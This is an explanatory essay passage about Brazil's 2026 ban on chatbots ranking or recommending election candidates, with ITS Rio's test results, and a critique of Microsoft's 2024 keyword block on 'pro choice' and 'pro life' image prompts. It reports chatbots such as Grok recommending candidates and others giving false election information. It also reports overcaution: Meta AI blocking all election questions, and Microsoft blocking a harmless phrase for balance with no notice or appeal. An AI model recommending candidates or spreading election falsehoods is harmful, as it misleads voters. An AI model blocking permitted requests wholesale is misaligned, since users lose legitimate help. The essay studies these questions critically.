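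In March 2026, a resolution by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) made it illegal for AI providers to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" (translated) candidates or parties, even when a user asks. It also forbids any direct or indirect favouring. In April, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

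A Brazilian research institute, ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots before and after the rule took effect. The researchers opened a new free account on each and started a new conversation for every question. They asked, for example, who the candidates for president were, whom to vote for and who would be best on crime. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked candidates:

| Chatbot | March 2026, before the rule | May 2026, after the rule |
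|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase that makes the rule seem to have backfired. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent. Meta AI had a perfect score in March because it was blocking all election questions, and Meta replaced the underlying model in April. The May percentages also imply only about 11 answers per chatbot, so one answer could change a chatbot's score by nine points.

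ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates as ranking, because courts had not yet settled what the word meant. Its count therefore included two very different answers. Grok advised voters concerned about crime to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best record, while Claude, when asked who was best, declined to choose and then summarised the polls. Most people would call only Grok's answer a recommendation.

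Even a chatbot that only lists the candidates has to put them in some order. A survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, found that chatbots named President Lula before his rival Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7 per cent of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, stresses that this is not a sign of political preference. Alphabetical order would put Flávio Bolsonaro first every time, whether by first name or surname. Shuffling the names for each user would even out any advantage across the electorate, but it wouldn't help candidates the chatbot leaves out. ITS Rio found that the answers rarely mentioned those with little support in the polls.

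Assessments of the ban differ partly because its terms are vague, like the word "political" in Minnesota's ban on political clothing at the polls. According to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026), the TSE's unit against disinformation told prosecutors on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked for recommendations. Two weeks earlier, the campaign group Ekō had reported that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates and gave false information, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

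The ban on suggesting and prioritising candidates also goes further than the Dutch evidence requires. An AI version of StemWijzer, which would show users how closely each party agrees with them, would probably break the Brazilian rule however accurate it was. A narrower ban would forbid a chatbot to endorse anyone but allow it to compare candidates on issues the voter chooses, so it could still give the kind of balanced answer that people on both sides tend to approve of.

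Companies also limit what they promise under the Brazilian rule. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan that the TSE required, states that its safeguards cannot remove every error, since the same question can produce different answers. The safeguards cover what ChatGPT generates but not content from other companies' apps that appears inside it, and a voter may not notice the difference.

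### Five questions about the abortion block

Five questions help to judge a symmetric block: what harm it targets, whether a narrower rule would prevent that harm, how clear its limits are, how long it lasts, and whether users are told about it and can appeal. Microsoft's March 2024 block on "pro choice" and "pro life" does better on some questions than on others.

The harm was real for "pro choice", but if Microsoft blocked "pro life" only for balance, that block prevented no harm and kept people from using the phrase.

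Checking finished pictures was a narrower alternative, and it would also have caught some of the violent car crashes, which the word block let through. Turning the pictures into cartoons would not have helped, because they would still have shown demons. Whether a check would have been enough in the first week depends on how often the model failed, which Microsoft could have measured.

The software could apply the limits simply by matching phrases, but users had to discover them by trial and error. A list of exact phrases also works only if its makers think of every spelling, which is presumably why Microsoft blocked "pro choce" as well.

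Microsoft announced no end date for its block. Brazil's ban on new AI images of candidates expires a day after the vote, but a block on a faulty prompt has no natural deadline. Microsoft could instead have tested each phrase weekly by generating a few hundred pictures, and unblocked it once almost none were gruesome. One phrase might then have come back before the other, which would have been fair if the model had stopped failing on it first.

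When a request was blocked, the notice said only that some words might be blocked, and users who kept trying risked losing access. Brazil's resolution sets a higher standard for certain posts that platforms must remove without a court order. The platform has to tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can also ask a court to restore the post. These provisions don't cover requests that a chatbot or image generator refuses, but Microsoft could have come close to the same standard by naming the blocked phrase, giving the reason, letting users have a person review the decision, and promising not to count the attempt towards a suspension.
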